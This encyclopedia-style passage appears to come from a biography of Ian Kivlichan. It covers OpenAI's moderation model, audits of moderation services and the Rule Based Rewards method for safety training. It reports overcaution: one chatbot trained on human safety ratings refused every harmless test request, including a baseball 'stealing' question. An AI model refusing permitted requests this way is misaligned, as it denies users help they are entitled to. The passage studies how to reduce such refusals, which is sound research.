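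In November 2026 the model was still free and remained OpenAI's standard moderation model. Developers can now request its scores in the same call that generates a chatbot's answer, including with GPT-6.2 Astra. The scores arrive only once the full answer is ready, so an application that displays text as it is generated may show harmful material before any flag appears. A refusal can also trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block. The model does not handle audio. Only approved organisations can use OpenAI's separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse.

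### Independent tests

The broadest audit of commercial moderation services predates the new model. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five services between March and August 2024, so they tested OpenAI's previous model. They used four datasets of hateful and harmless text. The table compares OpenAI with Perspective on three of them:

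| Dataset | OpenAI: harmless text flagged | OpenAI: hate missed | Perspective: harmless text flagged | Perspective: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (long comments) | 17.1% | 25.6% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| HateXplain (short, explicit posts) | 41.1% | 8.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| SBIC (stereotypes and implied hate) | 9.0% | 53.4% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Perspective's lead on Civil Comments means little, since Jigsaw published that dataset. On the other two datasets, both services flagged much harmless text that contained offensive words and missed more than half of the implied hate.

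Hartmann and colleagues also compared the scores of sentences that differed only in the word for a group. OpenAI's service appeared the least biased of the five, but words such as "gay" and "muslim" still contributed to its false alarms. In a sample of those false alarms, the researchers classed 10% as reclaimed slurs and 6% as replies that opposed hate speech. They recommended that providers give customers much clearer guidance on setting thresholds.

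Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested the new model and six other systems in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They generated more than 1.3 million English sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with hateful, neutral and positive phrases. OpenAI's scores for the hateful sentences varied the most, with a standard deviation of 0.369. The same phrases averaged 0.814 when they were about Christians and 0.417 when about "woke people".

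Some of this variation may follow from OpenAI's policy, which counts attacks on a religion as hate but attacks on unprotected groups as harassment. A low spread is not necessarily better. The moderation service of the French company Mistral gave the hateful sentences an average of 0.943 with little variation, but it also gave more than 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists, which OpenAI's model gave 0.02. OpenAI's model was lenient towards slurs in positive sentences. Its averages for slurs against Black people ranged from 0.018 to 0.142, compared with 0.855 to 0.998 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Whether such sentences should count as hate is a question of policy, and the sentences were artificial, so the study provides better evidence of disagreement between the systems than of any one system being right.

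Fasching and Lelkes also inferred that OpenAI's model flags a sentence as hateful when its score reaches about 0.40, a threshold they could not find in the model's documentation. By the formula above, a developer would choose 0.40 if they considered a missed violation one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of the model's language skills. It tested 13 systems on 1,341 messages in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and on translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Systems were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, here from 0 to 100. OpenAI's moderation service averaged 51, with 68 in Chinese and about 45 across the other three languages. Perspective averaged 28, and the best system, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, averaged 82.

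The test was somewhat unfair to OpenAI's service. About a fifth of the messages came from an automated search for inputs that fooled five existing systems, including OpenAI's. Chua and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.5 for every system that returned scores. The result is still a useful check on the 40-language test, which showed large improvements over the previous model but did not establish whether the new one was good enough for local speech.

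Another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-safeguard, averaged 82 on the same messages. It reads a written policy before judging each message, much as GPT-4 did in the 2023 method, and Chua and colleagues gave it the benchmark's own definitions of harm. The moderation service had to use OpenAI's fixed categories, which only roughly match those definitions, so part of the 31-point gap comes from the different policies rather than from how well the models handle the languages.

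## Rule-based rewards and his present role at OpenAI

Besides moderation models, which sort content that someone has already written, Kivlichan worked on training the chatbot itself to decline harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Tong Mu and Alec Helyar led the work, and Kivlichan was the sixth of ten authors. The same ten presented an earlier version at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML (listed in ML Anthology's *Kivlichan, Ian D*) before the full paper appeared at NeurIPS 2024.

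Two of his coauthors, Andrea Vallone and Lilian Weng, had helped write OpenAI's 2023 post on moderation with GPT-4. Another, John Schulman, was first author of the paper on PPO, the training algorithm used in the experiments. The others were Johannes Heidecke, Joshua Achiam, Molly Lin and Alex Beutel.

### How human ratings went wrong

Developers usually train a chatbot's behaviour in stages. The model first learns from example answers. People then rate several answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those ratings to give higher scores to answers people are likely to prefer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

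The raters' standards therefore reach the chatbot only through the reward model. When raters get vague instructions, they fill the gaps with their own assumptions. When ranking answers to people who had mentioned self-harm, some of OpenAI's raters preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Vague instructions can also make a model judgmental or too cautious.

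Even well-briefed raters can produce unbalanced data. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety ratings refused every harmless request in their test set. They had asked raters for varied answers to each request, but didn't specify how often a harmless request should include a refusal marked as bad. Only a third of the harmless requests had such an example, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety ratings made up 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers added refusals from a list of about 50 to the ratings data, and used this repaired data in all later comparisons.

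Kivlichan's papers at Jigsaw measured how much raters differ. In the rule-based rewards work, the OpenAI team tried to write its own standard precisely enough for a language model to apply.

### From written rules to a score

The method starts from two written policies. The content policy defines which requests are unsafe, and the behaviour policy sets out how the chatbot should respond to each kind. The experiments covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A request for malware calls for a "hard refusal", which consists of a brief apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help. Someone who expresses a wish to self-harm should get a "soft refusal", which acknowledges their feelings and declines to provide methods. The chatbot should comply with everything else, including borderline requests such as classifying a hateful text.

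Language models make more mistakes when they grade an answer against a whole policy than when they answer one narrow question about it. Mu and colleagues therefore split the policy into 21 yes-or-no statements, called propositions. Examples are that the answer apologises, that it refuses, that it criticises the user, or that it contains disallowed content. Scoring an answer then takes three steps:

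1. A grader model reads the request and the answer and judges each proposition. The probabilities it assigns to the words "yes" and "no" give the probability that the proposition is true.
2. Rules combine the propositions into classes. If a request calls for a hard refusal, a plain refusal is ideal, a refusal that lectures the user is less good, and compliance is unacceptable. The experiments used a finer version with five classes.
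3. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the reward model's score.

As a formula:

total reward = reward model's score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Each φᵢ is the probability of a proposition or class, and wᵢ is its weight. The following example uses invented numbers and only two classes, "ideal" with a weight of +2 and "unacceptable" with a weight of −3. In it, a user has asked for something the chatbot should refuse.

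| Answer | Reward model's score | Probability "ideal" | Probability "unacceptable" | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.0 + 1.8 − 0.15 = 2.65 |
| Harmful compliance | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 2.0 + 0.1 − 2.7 = −0.6 |

A reward model trained only on helpfulness prefers the harmful answer by 1.0. With the rules added, the refusal wins by 3.25.

The researchers did not choose the weights by hand in their main experiments. For each request, a model wrote four answers of known quality, for example one ideal refusal, two clumsy ones and one with the harmful content. A program then adjusted the weights to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all pairs of a better and a worse answer:

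max(0, 1 + reward of worse answer − reward of better answer)

The penalty disappears once the better answer leads by at least 1. In the invented example, the penalty is 2 without the rules and 0 with them. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 requests per category seem to be enough.

People did little of the labelling. The team used a model similar to the Moderation API to help select about 6,700 conversations, and researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions. Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot trained with specific rules, had needed people to annotate more than 14,000 conversations. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had already replaced much human feedback with a model's judgments, but it used broader principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer, and trained a reward model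 on those judgments. Rule-based rewards skip that step and directly lower the chatbot's reward during training when it refuses a harmless request, even if the human data contained few such refusals.

### Safety against needless refusals

The main experiment compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. One learned only from helpfulness data, another also learned from human safety ratings, and the third used the rules. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which version had written them. The test had 353 requests, 283 of them harmless.

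| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here combines the two percentages and gives both kinds of failure equal weight. On a test of this size, the percentages correspond to roughly ten harmful answers and eight needless refusals from the model trained with rules, compared with no harmful answers and about 43 needless refusals from the model trained on human ratings. A developer who considers one harmful answer as bad as four needless refusals would prefer the model trained on human ratings.

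The lead over helpfulness-only training is 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. Most of the requests were harmless, which raises the score of a model that rarely refuses anything. The difference is much clearer on 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The helpfulness-only model avoided disallowed content 69% of the time, the model trained with rules 96%, and the model trained on human ratings 99.8%. These figures come from the team's own grader. With Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, they were 86%, 95% and 99%, which is the same order but with a smaller gap between the first two models.

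One sample request asked for the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The model trained on human ratings refused, apparently because of the word "stealing", but the one trained with rules gave advice. All three models performed about equally well on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The rules can also correct an overcautious reward model. In experiments with a smaller chatbot, adding the rules to a reward model trained on human ratings reduced needless refusals by 16 percentage points. A developer with years of human data could therefore keep using that data and add rules where it causes problems.

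To test how efficiently each method used human work, the researchers cut the human safety data to 518 answers, the number they had labelled for the rules. With this reduced set, the smaller chatbot's F1 was 81.5, compared with 85.7 with the full human data and 94.1 with the rules. Mu and colleagues treat the comparison as rough because different people labelled the two sets.

The method depends heavily on the grader. The smallest model the team tried had an average accuracy of 44% on the propositions, worse than tossing a coin. Accuracy rose with model size, to 68%, 75% and then 94%. Even the largest model was right only 83% of the time about whether an answer was complete and accurate, though it almost never missed threatening language. The team had tuned the grader's instructions on the same answers, so its accuracy on new ones may be lower. Chatbots trained with weaker graders stayed about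 as safe but refused more harmless requests.

### What rules cannot settle

Rule-based rewards suit behaviour that people can break into explicit, easily checked parts. The quality of an essay is harder to define this way. Mu and colleagues suggest combining rules with human feedback, for example a rule against slang and human ratings of how well the argument holds together. They also warn that moving judgments from people to a language model reduces human supervision and may magnify the model's biases. Their automated tests used new requests and left out the fitted weights, but they relied on the same propositions as the training. A grader that misclassifies a certain kind of answer could therefore reward it in training and pass it in the test. This makes the human evaluation important despite its small size.

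The method also assumes that someone has already agreed on the right policy. In the hotline problem, for example, the rules for soft refusals favour answers that encourage the user to seek help but do not provide links or other resources. This stops the chatbot from giving a US number to someone in another country, but it also keeps the number from Americans who could use it. More accurate grading would not help, because the grader would already be applying the rule correctly. OpenAI would have to change the rule, perhaps to allow a hotline when the user's country is known. That change would at least be quick, since nobody would have to collect new ratings.

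Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) object in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* that a small, fixed set of rules cannot cover the variety of requests, and that applying a large set to every answer wastes effort on irrelevant rules. They built a pool of 100 rules and trained a model to pick five for each pair of answers, favouring those that were relevant to the request and on which the two answers differed most. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model had the highest safety score on the public RewardBench ranking in January 2025.

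The objection applies only partly to OpenAI's method. Most of its 21 propositions concern the form of an answer, such as whether it apologises or lectures, and can be applied to almost any refusal. Differences in subject matter for "disallowed content", which the grader judges using the written content policy. If that policy omits a kind of harm, adding propositions about tone will not help. Li and colleagues also use their rules to label data for a reward model, so they keep the intermediate step where OpenAI's human ratings had gone wrong.

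### Models that reason about the policy

With rule-based rewards, the chatbot doesn't need to read the written policy, because it learns from scores produced by the grader and the weights. OpenAI's later reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, can use the policy text directly. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the o1 models followed the company's content policy better than earlier models on its hardest internal tests, and reasoning can significantly improve enforcement of safety policies. OpenAI added that the same abilities could form the basis for dangerous applications.

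OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (March 2025) describes a reasoning model trained to work directly from safety specifications written by people, an approach similar to what the company calls deliberative alignment. The model helped staff find ambiguities in the policies, much as GPT-4 had in the 2023 moderation method, and was part of the system that checked users' requests and the finished images. A model that can interpret a policy may better handle cases that no written proposition covers, though its interpretation may be harder to predict than a fixed rule. It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses rule-based rewards alongside these methods.

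### His role at OpenAI

Kivlichan co-authored the system cards for GPT-4o and o1, in which OpenAI describes each model's risks and safety tests. His name appears in the GPT-4o author list reproduced in the references of *WolBanking77* (2025), a paper on banking requests spoken in Wolof. Such lists name hundreds of people and give little information about what each person did.

OpenAI's credits for o1 list him among 14 people under "Safety Research", along with Helyar and Vallone from the rule-based rewards paper and three of his coauthors on the moderation model. He is on neither of the separate lists for the project's safety leads and the company's safety leadership.

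Safety Research is part of Safety Systems, the organisation responsible for making OpenAI's models safe to release. In the job advertisement *Technical Lead, Safety Research*, OpenAI describes the team's aim as improving the company's ability to build robust, safe behaviour into models. Rule-based rewards fit that aim closely. Safety Systems also works on extreme risks. Its Preparedness team, for which OpenAI advertises a post in *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, tracks what the most capable models can do and whether safeguards are keeping pace with them.

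Two of Kivlichan's coauthors have held senior positions in this organisation. Heidecke was its head by April 2025, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Johannes Heidecke* (2025). On an undated personal page, *Alex Beutel*, Beutel reports leading Safety Research, including safety training, oversight and interpretability. Like Kivlichan, Beutel came to OpenAI from Google.

Kivlichan's position after 2024 is less certain. The o1 system card, from December 2024, is the latest work in *Ian D. Kivlichan*, a bibliography last updated in November 2025. The bibliography leaves out company posts, such as the one announcing the moderation model, so the lack of later entries does not mean he had stopped working at OpenAI.

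Kivlichan's absence from one later list of contributors does not show whether he has left OpenAI. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) credits Mu, Helyar and Heidecke for work on two OpenAI models with downloadable weights, but not Kivlichan or Beutel. The firm evidence shows that Kivlichan worked in safety research at OpenAI in late 2024. His current title is unknown, as is whether he still works there in December 2026.

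No talk, interview or personal post giving Kivlichan's own views on AI safety is readily available. The arguments for rule-based rewards come from a paper with ten authors, and the system cards give OpenAI's position, so neither is evidence of what he personally thinks about, for example, how dangerous advanced AI is or how quickly companies should develop it.
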